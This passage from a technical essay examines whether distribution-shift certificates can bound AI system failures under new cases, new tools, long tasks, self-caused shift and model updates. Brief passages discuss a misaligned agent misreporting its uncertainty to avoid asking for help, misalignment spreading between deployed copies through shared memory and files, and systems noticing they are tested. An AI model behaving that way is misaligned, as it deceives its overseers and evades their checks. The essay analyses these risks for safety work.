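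Unfamiliar inputs have proved difficult to recognize in practice. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of each level during training. An agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then gave agents the option of handing over to an expert. Agents that used elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to ask for help did no better than agents that asked at random at the start of a level.

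Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help when its preferred action has a low probability; under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that is making no progress will eventually ask. The second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. Plaut describes the results as "moderate success at best".

Language models did better in a different test. In 144 simulated tasks with software tools, the researchers told 12 models when to quit a risky task. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that they did not compare these instructions with a prompt that just asks for safe behaviour, so the gain may not come from the option to quit. An automatic evaluator gave the scores, and the tasks came from a single benchmark.

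All this assumes that the system reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would misreport it and avoid asking for help. He intends the method for training, when an agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to ask about it, not for catching a deceptive system after deployment. The habit of asking would then have to carry over from training to dangerous use, as Yudkowsky says alignment must.

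## Whether situations absent from training lie at a finite distance

The five views first disagree about situations that P never produces. If these lie at a finite distance from P, a large enough ball around P contains them, and one can then ask how useful its certificate is. No finite radius is enough if the distance is infinite.

### A share of new cases

Suppose that a share $s$ of deployment cases has no counterpart in training, while the rest follow P. For example, a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs starts to receive pictures of foxes. If N is the distribution of the new cases, then

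$$Q=(1-s)\,P+s\,N.$$

To compute an f-divergence, first imagine that P gave the new cases a tiny probability $\delta$. Their weight would be $t=s/\delta$, and they would add $\delta f(t)=s\,f(t)/t$ to the divergence. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, $t$ goes to infinity, so the result depends on how $f(t)/t$ behaves for large $t$. It grows like $\log t$ for KL and like $t$ for chi-square, so both distances are infinite for every $s$ above zero, even if only one case in a billion is new. For total variation and squared Hellinger distance, it settles at ½. Adding the contribution of the old cases, whose weight falls to $1-s$, gives

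$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)=s,\qquad H(Q,P)=\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

Total variation allows an outcome with no probability under P to receive some, but KL divergence does not. Rahimian and Mehrotra report that Bayraksan and Love call this "popping" the outcome.

For the system that fails on 1% of cases under P, a new share of 5% gives these results:

| Distance | Distance between P and Q | Highest failure rate in a ball of that radius |
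|---|---|---|
| KL(Q, P) | infinite | no certificate |
| Chi-square | infinite | no certificate |
| KL(P, Q), the reverse order | 0.051 nats | 8% |
| Hellinger | 0.16 | 10.2% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 6% |

If the system fails on every new case, its true failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. The total variation certificate is very close to this. The other two finite certificates are higher because their balls also contain distributions that make the old failures much more common.

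A developer can make the KL distance finite by adding a few invented cases to the centre of the ball. If P gave the new cases a probability of one in a billion, Q would lie 0.84 nats away, and the chi-square distance would be 2.5 million. But the certificate at a KL radius of 0.84 nats bounds the failure rate at about 32%, far worse than the 5.95% bound from counting every new case as a failure.

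Even when the distance is finite, the ball used in a paper may exclude new cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most work on total variation uses a *restricted* ball, which admits only distributions on the support of P. The restriction matters a great deal when losses vary widely. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 1 and 5 and an average of 0.14, the highest average over a restricted ball of radius 0.05 is 0.14 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.39. If a loss of 1,000 is possible outside the support, the highest average over the unrestricted ball is 50.14.

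Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a Hellinger certificate for any loss between 0 and a maximum $M$. It requires only the mean and variance of the loss under P, so the model can be a black box, and they applied it to large image classifiers. They count the appearance of previously unseen classes among the shifts that occur in practice. Writing $m$ for the mean loss and $V$ for its variance, and putting in the Hellinger distance of the mixture, turns their bound into

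$$m+2\sqrt{s(1-s)\,V}+s\Big(M-m-\frac{V}{M-m}\Big).$$

In the example, the three terms are 1.0%, 4.3% and 4.9%. The last term assigns nearly the maximum loss to every new case. The formula does not depend on N, so the bound is the same whether the system handles foxes perfectly or always gets them wrong.

The finite distances therefore limit how often new cases occur, but provide no information about what the system does in them. To bring the certificate down to 2%, someone has to show that new cases make up no more than about 1% of the total. Data from P can't show this because they contain no new cases.

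If every deployment case is new, the finite distances don't help. Arjovsky writes that all f-divergences become arbitrarily large when an attacker alters every picture so that P could not have produced it. That is wrong for total variation and Hellinger distance, which never exceed 1, but their certificates are vacuous at that distance. The same problem arises if the ball is centred on a finite sample. Weber and colleagues note that every continuous distribution lies at Hellinger distance 1 from the sample, so they centre the ball on P and allow for sampling error separately.

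### Near and far in a chosen metric

With a Wasserstein ball, the cost of including a new case depends on how far it lies from the old ones. For the mixture above, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives

$$W_1(Q,P)=s\,W_1(N,P),$$

so a small share of distant cases can lie inside a modest ball.

This does not make the certificate correct. Suppose a cold wave makes 5% of days 40 degrees colder. Q then lies at most 0.05 × 40 = 2 degrees from P, inside the ball for which the heating controller was certified to waste at most €26 a day on average. But if the limit of €3 per degree came from ordinary days, and pipes burst in extreme cold at a cost of €10,000 a day, the average waste is about €519 a day. The bound fails because waste rises by far more than €3 per degree on the extremely cold days.

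The distance also depends on the metric, and a well-chosen one can improve on an f-divergence. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the grey levels in an observed picture with those in the true picture and in a pathological one. The pathological picture is closer to the observed one in KL divergence (2.33 against 5.05), so a KL ball of radius 3 contains it and excludes the true picture. In Wasserstein distance, the true picture is closer (30.7 against 84.0). *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) adopts the Wasserstein metric partly because it treats neighbouring shades as similar.

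However, the size of a change in colour does not determine its consequences. Arjovsky gives examples in both directions. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing pixels so slightly that people barely notice. A picture of a cow on a beach is far in pixels from one of a cow on grass, but the right answer for both is "cow". A ball large enough to contain the beach picture also contains a great many strange pictures that nobody will ever take.

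"Give 5.0 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times the first, while "administer five milligrams" differs from "give 5.0 mg" by many characters and means the same. If a developer measures distance by the number of characters changed, two different texts are always at least 1 apart. The Lipschitz constant of the 0–1 loss is therefore at most 1, and the failure rate plus $\varepsilon$ is a valid certificate for any language model. But the Wasserstein distance based on this count is never smaller than the total variation distance, so the certificate is never better than the one from total variation. To improve on it, the developer would have to know that no single-character change can turn a success into a failure, which is hard to believe given the example of the two doses.

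Could one learn the metric from data instead? *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) starts with pairs of cases that should or should not count as similar. It then looks for the matrix $\Lambda$ in

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^\top\Lambda\,(x-x')}$$

that brings the similar pairs together while keeping the dissimilar pairs apart. Somebody still has to judge the pairs, and the pairs come from known cases. If no training picture contains sand, the "amount of sand" is the same in both members of every pair, so its weight has no effect on any of their distances. Any weight fits the data equally well, and the learned metric could place a beach next door or a thousand miles away.

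Sometimes there is no sensible metric. *TPO* (2026) describes a method for training language models on preferences from several groups. Because the groups "have no natural geometry", it sets the distance between any two different groups to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance between group proportions equal to total variation. It uses separate Wasserstein balls within each group. The proportions cover only a fixed list of groups, so this part of the set, as in GroupDRO, omits unrecorded groups.

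### What a new tool adds

Every distance discussed so far compares two distributions on one common space of outcomes, as the definitions in Kuhn and colleagues make explicit. A picture of a fox is still a picture, so P and Q describe the same kind of object. A new affordance, such as a tool that a developer gives an agent, can change that by letting the agent take actions and produce results that the test records have no entry for. Somebody then has to draw up a common list of outcomes before the distance between P and Q is defined.

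Take an office assistant, a language model that reads and edits files, which fails on 1% of test tasks. Its owner then gives it internet access, and it uses the internet in 30% of tasks. The distance between P and Q depends on how the owner records a case:

- If a case is just the task, the distance is zero, as it was for the retrained system whose prompts stayed the same.
- If the list of outcomes includes "used the internet", P gives that entry a probability of zero. The total variation distance is at least 0.30, with a certificate of at least 31%, and the KL distance is infinite.
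- The owner might have let the assistant request internet access during the tests and refused every time. If it made a request in 30% of tests, the owner could file refused and granted requests under one heading, "requested the internet". If nothing else in the records differs, the distance is zero again, although a refused request cannot leak a customer database.

Mathematically, one can always combine the old and new outcomes into one set and give the new ones zero probability under P, which leads back to the mixture calculation. But the resulting numbers then depend as much on how finely the owner divided the outcomes as on what the assistant does.

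A Wasserstein distance requires even more decisions, because someone has to define how far "looked up a train time" is from "posted the customer database on a public site". If distance is the number of actions changed, both may be one web request away from the tests. A metric based on harm would separate them, but the owner would then have to foresee the harms.

The tool also changes the largest possible loss. Suppose an offline assistant can at worst destroy files worth €1,000, while an online one can cause a leak that costs €1 million. If 1% of tasks are of a new kind, the allowance for them is up to €10 per task for the offline assistant and up to €10,000 for the online one. A certificate for the online assistant that still uses the €1,000 maximum is therefore wrong, even if its radius is right.

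How often the assistant uses the internet depends partly on the assistant, so tests without internet access cannot establish it. The owner can instead impose a limit, for example with a gateway that grants access in at most 1% of tasks. If the assistant behaves exactly as before in the other 99%, the total variation distance is at most 0.01 and the certified bound on the failure rate is 2%. This is a sound way to justify a radius if the assistant cannot get around the limit and having the tool does not change how it handles the remaining tasks.

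### Measuring the distance on scores

A defender of the ball can avoid many of these choices by measuring the distance on a summary of each case, such as its loss. By the data-processing inequality, this distance is never larger than the distance between the full cases, and it can be finite even when the full distance is infinite. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and no image from the new machine could have come from the old one. The two distributions of images are then infinitely far apart in KL divergence. But if the model's losses followed an exponential distribution with mean 1 before the change and mean 1.2 after it, the distance between the two loss distributions is only $1.2-1-\log 1.2\approx0.018$ nats.

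Cauchois and colleagues define their set to include every distribution of inputs and labels whose scores stay within the ball, even distributions made up entirely of new inputs. Namkoong and colleagues say the main limitation of KL divergence is that it becomes infinite when a distribution puts probability outside the support of P. They think this matters little in practice because they measure shift on real-valued costs, which can often naturally be assumed to have a long, continuous tail under P.

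Beyond the range of the data, the assumed tail of P determines the distance. Suppose that the average cost under P is 1, and that the deployment distribution Q matches P except that 5% of cases are of a new kind, with costs spread evenly between 100 and 101. If costs under P follow an exponential distribution, Q lies about 4.8 nats away. If their density is $2/(1+x)^3$, which also has a mean of 1, the distance is only about 0.46 nats, but a KL ball gives no finite bound on the average cost for a tail that heavy. If the new cases have higher costs than any possible under P, even the distance between the cost distributions is infinite. With the 0–1 loss, this happens if the system never fails under P but fails on the new cases.

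Bounding the distance in advance is harder. For example, the earlier system with a 1% failure rate might be deployed where 5% of cases are new.

| Failure rate on the new cases | Overall failure rate | KL distance between the failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.45% | 0.0009 nats |
| 50% | 3.45% | 0.019 nats |
| 100% | 5.95% | 0.058 nats |

In every row, the KL distance between the cases themselves is infinite. To pick a row, the developer has to know how often the system fails on the new cases. A developer who knows that rate can calculate the overall failure rate directly and doesn't need a ball. Otherwise, the developer has to use the last row, where a radius of 0.058 nats gives a certificate of 5.95%, the same figure as counting every new case as a failure. The argument is circular whenever the only support for the radius is a belief about the same losses that the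 certificate should bound.

It isn't circular if the evidence comes from somewhere else, and deployment is one such source. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, consider a classifier of freshwater insects that will meet species missing from its training data. They want it to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from new species, so that a scientist can examine them. They use a clean sample of known species, an unlabelled sample from the field, and an upper limit on the share $\alpha$ of new species in the field. An *anomaly detector* gives each insect a score for how unusual it looks. Let $F_0(u)$ be the share of clean cases that score at most $u$, and $F_m(u)$ the share of field cases. The corresponding share of the new species is then

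$$F_a(u)=\frac{F_m(u)-(1-\alpha)\,F_0(u)}{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, and 98% of clean cases and 93.35% of field cases score at most $u$. Then $F_a(u)=(0.9335-0.931)/0.05=5\%$. An alarm for every score above $u$ catches 95% of the new insects and sends 2% of the familiar ones to the scientist unnecessarily. The new insects that raise no alarm make up 0.25% of all cases. If the scientist makes no mistakes, a classifier that fails on 1% of known species then has an overall failure rate of at most 1.2%, instead of 5.95%.

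The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier treats the new species. In theory, even a poor anomaly detector meets the target, though with more false alarms. Overestimating $\alpha$ also only adds false alarms, as long as new species tend to get higher scores than old ones. But the method needs a great deal of data when new cases are rare. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the theorem requires about 1.3 million cases in each sample to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a threshold set to catch 95% of new cases catches at least 90%. With $\alpha$ at 50%, about 8,000 are enough. In simulations with smaller samples, detection often fell short of the target.

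The guarantee also assumes that new cases in the future will come from the same distribution as those in the field sample, so it may not cover a beetle species that invades next year. The field sample has to come from deployment, so the protection begins only after the system has encountered such cases. This delay is acceptable for counting insects, but not where the first failure may be a disaster.

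A design limit can supply the evidence earlier. If a customer service agent loses an average of €1 per case under P and its payment system blocks any loss above €50, its average loss is at most €0.95 + €2.50 = €3.45 when 5% of cases are new. This bound holds whatever the new cases are, because the payment system enforces the limit on them too.

A record of earlier changes can also provide evidence about cases nobody has seen. Suppose a hospital group has replaced scanners ten times, and the losses never moved by more than 0.02 nats. If the eleventh replacement is a random draw from the same population of changes, the chance that it causes a larger shift than any of the previous ten is at most 1 in 11. This reasoning requires a population of similar changes, and the owner of an office assistant that is about to go online for the first time has no such record.

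## Whether the distance stays small over long tasks and as the system changes

Each photograph a classifier sorts is a separate case, but when an office assistant works for hours on one task, the case is the record of the whole task, including hundreds of steps that each depend on earlier ones. The distribution of these records in deployment can be far from the distribution in testing even if every step looks almost the same in both.

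### How small differences add up

Let $z_1,\dots,z_T$ be what happens at each of the $T$ steps of a task. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each given the history before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so averaging $\log(Q/P)$ over deployment gives the *chain rule*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z_t\mid\text{history}),\,P(z_t\mid\text{history})\big)\Big].$$

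The total distance is the sum of the distances at each step, averaged over the histories that occur in deployment. No term is negative, so later steps can't reduce the total.

Suppose each step contributes 0.01 nats, roughly the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. A single toss says almost nothing about which coin it is. But a thousand tosses give about 570 heads instead of 500, a gap of more than four standard deviations, and the KL distance reaches 10 nats. For Hellinger distance $H$ and independent steps, the quantity $1-H^2$ multiplies from step to step, so

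$$H_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{1-(1-H^2)^T},$$

and a distance of 0.05 a step grows to 0.96 over 1,000 steps. The table gives the resulting certificates for a system that fails on 1% of whole tasks under P.

| Steps | KL distance at 0.01 nats a step | Certificate | Hellinger distance at 0.05 a step | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8% | 0.16 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 36% | 0.47 | 49% |
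| 1,000 | 10 | vacuous | 0.96 | vacuous |

AI systems are taking on longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.6 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. If the number of steps grew in proportion, a 100-step task would become one of about 340 steps, and at 0.01 nats a step the KL certificate would rise from 36% to over 80%. This is only a rough illustration, because METR measures human hours, not steps. METR also lowered its recent figures by up to 20% in a March 2026 correction, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

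### Errors that compound

The distance at each step may grow during a task, because one mistake can lead to situations where further mistakes are likely. This problem is well known in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to copy an expert from recordings.

Suppose a learner chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell that such a learner can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. If a car trained on recordings of an expert driver drifts towards the verge, it soon sees a view of the road that never appears in the recordings, because the expert never drifted. The learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to $T$ steps.

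They also describe a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose it makes one error per 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item. In use, it sees only its own last prediction, so an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. Their formula gives about 5 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If errors did not carry forward, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

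### How feedback can keep a process on course

A system that notices when it goes off course and corrects itself can keep its state at any given time close to its distribution under P, even over a long task. Suppose waves push a ship about at random, by around 0.7 km an hour, and in deployment a current also pushes it 0.1 km an hour in one direction. The current adds about 0.01 nats an hour to the distance from P. Without correction, the ship is on average 100 km off course after 1,000 hours, and its position alone is about 10 nats from its distribution under P. If an autopilot removes a tenth of the deviation every hour, the average deviation levels off at 1 km, and the ship's position at any given hour is never more than 0.2 nats from its distribution under P.

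The complete record of the voyage is still 10 nats away, because the chain rule adds up the divergence from every hour, even with feedback. What the developer can certify therefore depends on the loss. If the loss is the average hourly penalty for being off course, a radius of 0.2 nats for the hourly positions is enough. If a single collision ruins the voyage, the hourly certificate bounds only the chance of a collision in a given hour, and over 1,000 hours those chances can add up to near certainty.

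Ross and colleagues prove a version of this reply for imitation. Suppose the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish the task with at most $u$ extra loss. The learner's total extra loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows with the length of the task instead of its square. Here $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and a developer can sample those only by running the learner. In each round of their algorithm, DAgger, the learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

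But recovery is not always possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that even algorithms that can query the expert do no better than ones that simply copy the expert in the worst case.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that copying compounds errors less than people thought. They train the learner to give the expert's actions the highest possible probability, which is also how developers train language models to predict text. Their proof looks at whether the learner departs from the expert at any point in a task, so it doesn't matter how badly things go afterwards. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and is one of $N$ candidate policies, then with probability $1-\delta$ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

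$$\frac{8R\log(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $n$ the number of recorded tasks. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, that is 1.4% of $R$ at 95% confidence, whether a task has ten steps or ten thousand. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner do worse relative to the expert.

This removes the compounding of learning errors, but the theorem assumes that the world behaves the same way in use as it did in the recordings. It also requires the learner to use the same rule throughout the task. If each step requires its own rule, the number of candidate rules multiplies with each step and the dependence on task length returns.

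Physical control, where actions such as the angle of a joint vary continuously, is harder. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine would settle down if left alone. In their construction, the recordings of the expert fit two machines, and the expert's corrections for one destabilize the other. An imitator that copies the corrections well therefore risks applying them to the wrong machine, while one that did nothing would be stable but would copy the expert poorly.

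Simchowitz and colleagues also find that copying works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, since they then include examples of recovery. Planning several actions at a time can also help. But if the machine is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert avoids exponential growth in every case. A developer who relies on feedback to keep the distance small therefore has to know that the feedback works under Q as well as under P.

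### Shift that the system causes

The current in the ship example is the same whichever autopilot is on board. In other applications the system changes its own surroundings. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss that matters is then

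$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

which they call the *performative risk*. Changing $\theta$ changes both the loss on each case and the cases themselves.

Robust training makes this circular, because the ball determines which model the developer gets, and the model determines whether the deployment distribution lies in the ball. Suppose a bank's model puts some weight on an applicant's number of credit cards, and applicants respond by changing that number by half the weight. With a radius of zero, training gives a weight of 4, so applicants change the number by 2. If each extra unit of radius lowers the weight by 1, a radius of $\varepsilon$ leads to a change of $0.5\,(4-\varepsilon)$, and the ball contains the deployment distribution once $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.33. But if each extra unit raised the weight by 2, applicants would change the number by $2+\varepsilon$,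 and the deployment distribution would lie outside the ball at every radius.

Perdomo and colleagues break the circle by assuming a limit on how strongly the world reacts. For some constant $b$ and every pair of models,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le b\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

If the old data were collected while a model $\theta_0$ was in use, the new model's distribution lies within $b\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$ of the old one. The Lipschitz bound then gives a certificate whose radius grows with the size of the update. But the bank must know $b$, and observing how people reacted to past models gives only a lower bound on it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no finite $b$, in which the outcome is always 1 if the model predicts less than a half and always 0 otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest outcomes then alternates between predicting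 1 and 0 forever.

If the reaction is weak enough, retraining settles on a *stable* model, one that is already the best choice for the data it produces. The condition is $b<\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's slope can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that until then, each retrained model soon faces the same problem as the last, and people are using a model that is not optimal.

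Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, extend this to Wasserstein balls. At their stable point, the model is the best robust choice for a ball centred on data from its own use, so the radius, which may vary with the model, no longer has to cover the reaction to a new model. They prove that repeated robust retraining reaches such a point if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Such conditions can be hard to meet. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls the assumptions of an earlier robust method unrealistic, including one on how its worst-case distributions respond to the model. The developer must also put every intermediate model into use to collect its data, which a bank can tolerate more easily than the operator of a power station.

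A developer can avoid having to learn from deployment by predicting the reaction to a model and allowing for error in the prediction. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) puts a KL ball around the predicted distribution for each possible model. If the true distribution under the chosen model lies inside that model's ball, the worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the true risk. Xue and Sun tested this on credit data with simulated applicants who adjusted their records to get a better score. When the applicants' responsiveness could differ widely from the assumed level, robust training improved the worst result. In another experiment, where the prediction was exactly right, ordinary training did better.

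Xue and Sun say that the radius is typically hard to choose without additional information. They suggest either listing the reactions that seem possible and making the radius large enough to cover them all, or collecting a few cases from the new environment and picking the radius that performs best on them. The first method depends on how complete the list is, and the second again depends on data from deployment.

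### A radius that depends on the controller

In engineering, a developer can sometimes calculate the needed radius before deployment. Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, design a controller for a machine whose state at each step is a linear function of its previous state and the control input, plus a random disturbance. They have $n$ recorded runs and an approximate model of the machine. For each candidate controller, they replay the recorded disturbances through the model to predict the machine's behaviour, and centre a Wasserstein ball on the prediction.

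Its radius has two parts:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{average departure from the recorded runs})+\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{amplification of disturbances}).$$

The departure is the distance between the path predicted under the new controller and the recorded path. The amplification is the largest factor by which the controlled machine can magnify a disturbance, and $\kappa$ bounds the sampling error in the disturbances. The number $\gamma$ must be less than 1 and greater than the model's error times the amplification. Engineers call this a *small-gain condition*, and it prevents errors in the model from compounding through feedback.

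With $\gamma=0.2$, $\kappa=0.5$ and an amplification of 3, a controller whose runs depart from the recorded ones by 4 on average needs a radius of 2.9. With the same amplification, a controller with a departure of 12 needs 4.9. The design procedure therefore accounts for the shift each controller would cause, and picks the controller with the lowest worst-case loss once that shift is included. With high confidence, the true behaviour lies in the ball.

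The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The machine must be linear and unchanging over time, sensors must measure its full state, and the model's error must have a known limit. The disturbances must have light tails and follow the same distribution in use as in the recordings. For long tasks, the provable value of $\kappa$ also shrinks extremely slowly as data is added. With a four-number state and a ten-step task, halving it takes about a trillion times as much data. Micheli and colleagues therefore suggest tuning $\kappa$ by cross-validation, which gives up the proof.

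The calculation is possible because a few equations describe how the machine responds to any controller in the class. Nobody has comparable equations for how customers and colleagues respond to a new office assistant, or a limit on how wrong such equations could be.

### When the system itself changes

A certificate bounds the expected loss of one fixed system. Write $\ell_\theta$ for the loss of the system that the developer tested. If a successor $\theta'$ replaces it, then for every Q

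$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\theta'}]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_{\theta'}-\ell_\theta].$$

The old certificate bounds the first term but not the second, however large its radius. The second term can be large even if Q equals P, as in the earlier example of a system that got further training while its prompts stayed the same.

For small updates, the second term may be manageable. With 0–1 loss, it is at most the share of cases on which the two systems give different answers. An operator can measure that share by running the successor alongside the old system on live cases, without acting on the successor's answers. If the old system is certified to fail on at most 8% of cases and the two systems disagree on 3%, the successor fails on at most 11%, apart from sampling error.

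This works much less well for an agent than for a classifier. While the successor runs silently, it sees only the situations that the old agent gets into. Once its own choices take effect, it may get into others, so the measured disagreement can understate the difference between the two agents. An imitator's error on the expert's recordings can understate its error when acting on its own for the same reason.

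A system with persistent memory changes without any retraining. If the memory counts as part of the system, every new entry creates an untested system. If it counts as part of the case, the system stays fixed, but a month of use may produce memory contents that had zero probability in tests that began with an empty memory, which would make the KL distance infinite. Clearing the memory before each task avoids the problem but loses the benefits of persistent memory.

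Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how such a change could become dangerous. Companies commonly assess a model's motivations before deployment, but one copy might adopt a harmful goal in a rare situation during use and pass it to other copies through shared code, memory files or text on the internet. The post gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. It calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term route to a consistently hostile AI system, though still quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough.

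Such spread also means that failures can't be treated as independent. If each of a thousand copies has an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten will fail at once. If a fault in one copy can spread to all the others, the same 1% average failure rate might instead come from a 1% chance that all thousand fail together.

### Testing each version again

The natural response is to recertify after every change, as Lamb and colleagues require when an operator replaces the monitored model. Repeated certification weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly. To be 95% sure that all of 20 successive certificates are valid, a developer can issue each at 99.75% confidence. If 100 of 10,000 fresh test cases fail, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the failure rate, compared with 2.2% at 95% confidence.

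Justifying the radius again is harder. The new tests show how the new system behaves under test conditions, but the old estimate of the distance between test and deployment conditions may no longer apply. A more capable system may affect its surroundings more strongly, work on longer tasks, or be better at noticing that it is being tested. Redwood Research makes the related point that several past deployments in which misalignment didn't spread are somewhat reassuring about a similar model in a similar setting, but notably less so about a more capable one, because greater capability is what would make the spread possible.

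If developers can test the new system only in safe conditions, they can still release it in stages, perhaps starting with 1% of tasks and a low spending limit. The records from each stage become the centre of the next ball, so the radius has to cover only the next increase in scope, and the distances from earlier stages do not accumulate. This is sensible where failures at each stage are survivable and problems appear on a small scale before a large one. However, the early stages deliberately leave out high stakes, as any safe test does.

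A system that learns continuously may change faster than anyone can retest it. The developer could then certify the learning procedure instead of each version, treating it as the fixed system and its entire period of use as a single case. But each test would then be a complete simulated deployment, and ten independent tests without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26%. A case that covers months of use may also contain millions of steps, over which differences from the simulation can add up.

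## How large real shifts are and whether the distance can be measured

A certificate for a radius of 0.1 nats is useful only if someone can show that the deployment distribution is within 0.1 nats of P. By 2022, computing the certificate was no longer the main obstacle, even for large networks. Weber and colleagues certified classifiers far too large for earlier methods but left open how to measure the distance from P.

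### A certificate for networks of any size

Weber and colleagues represent each distribution by the square roots of its probabilities. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so they form an arrow of length 1 in a space with one dimension per outcome. The Hellinger distance $H$ determines the angle between the arrows for P and Q, because the cosine of that angle is $1-H^2$.

For 0–1 loss, the arrow for P has a component of length $\sqrt p$ in the directions of the failures and one of length $\sqrt{1-p}$ in the directions of the successes. It therefore leans away from the successes by an angle of $\arcsin\sqrt p$. The worst distribution in the ball leans further by $\arccos(1-H^2)$, which gives the sine formula in the 1% example. The same geometry gives the general bound behind the earlier formula for a share of new cases. For a loss with maximum $M$, mean $m$ and variance $V$, the worst-case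 risk at radius $\rho$ is at most

$$m+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt V+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big(M-m-\frac{V}{M-m}\Big),$$

as long as the radius is not too large. With 0–1 loss and a 5% error rate, the limit is about 0.88, where the bound reaches 100%.

The certified bound is lower when the loss varies less from case to case. Suppose two systems have an average loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One has a loss of 1 on a tenth of its cases and 0 on the rest, and the other has a loss of 0.1 on every case. At a radius of 0.2, the bound is 0.32 for the first and 0.17 for the second. The mean and variance are estimated from a sample, so the method replaces them with cautious limits that make the whole certificate hold with 99% probability.

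The experiments used images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, reviews from Yelp and sentence pairs from SNLI, with models including the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 and the language model BERT. Weber and colleagues describe their certificates as the first non-vacuous ones at the scale of ImageNet. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the formula gives a worst-case error of 12.9% at a radius of 0.1, 23.8% at 0.2 and 66% at 0.5.

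They also compared the certificates with actual losses under changed class proportions. If the pictures within each class stay the same, the distance depends only on the proportions $p_k$ and $q_k$:

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}.$$

One experiment generated 100,000 random changes to CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding new ones. The certificates held but were clearly higher than the actual losses, because random changes rarely hit the worst case and a certificate must also cover every other kind of shift of the same size. For example, if one of ten equally common classes disappears, the Hellinger distance is 0.23. A classifier with a 5% error rate then has an error rate of at most 5.6% on the remaining cases, but its certificate is 27%.

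The certificate was much tighter on Colored MNIST, where the digits 0–4 are green and 5–9 red in training, and the colours are swapped in the test set. The classifier learns the colours instead of the shapes. Pictures with swapped colours never occur under P, so they count as new cases, with share $s$. For a classifier with no errors under P, the certificate equals $s$. A classifier that gets every swapped digit wrong also has error rate $s$, so the close match comes from the choice of example.

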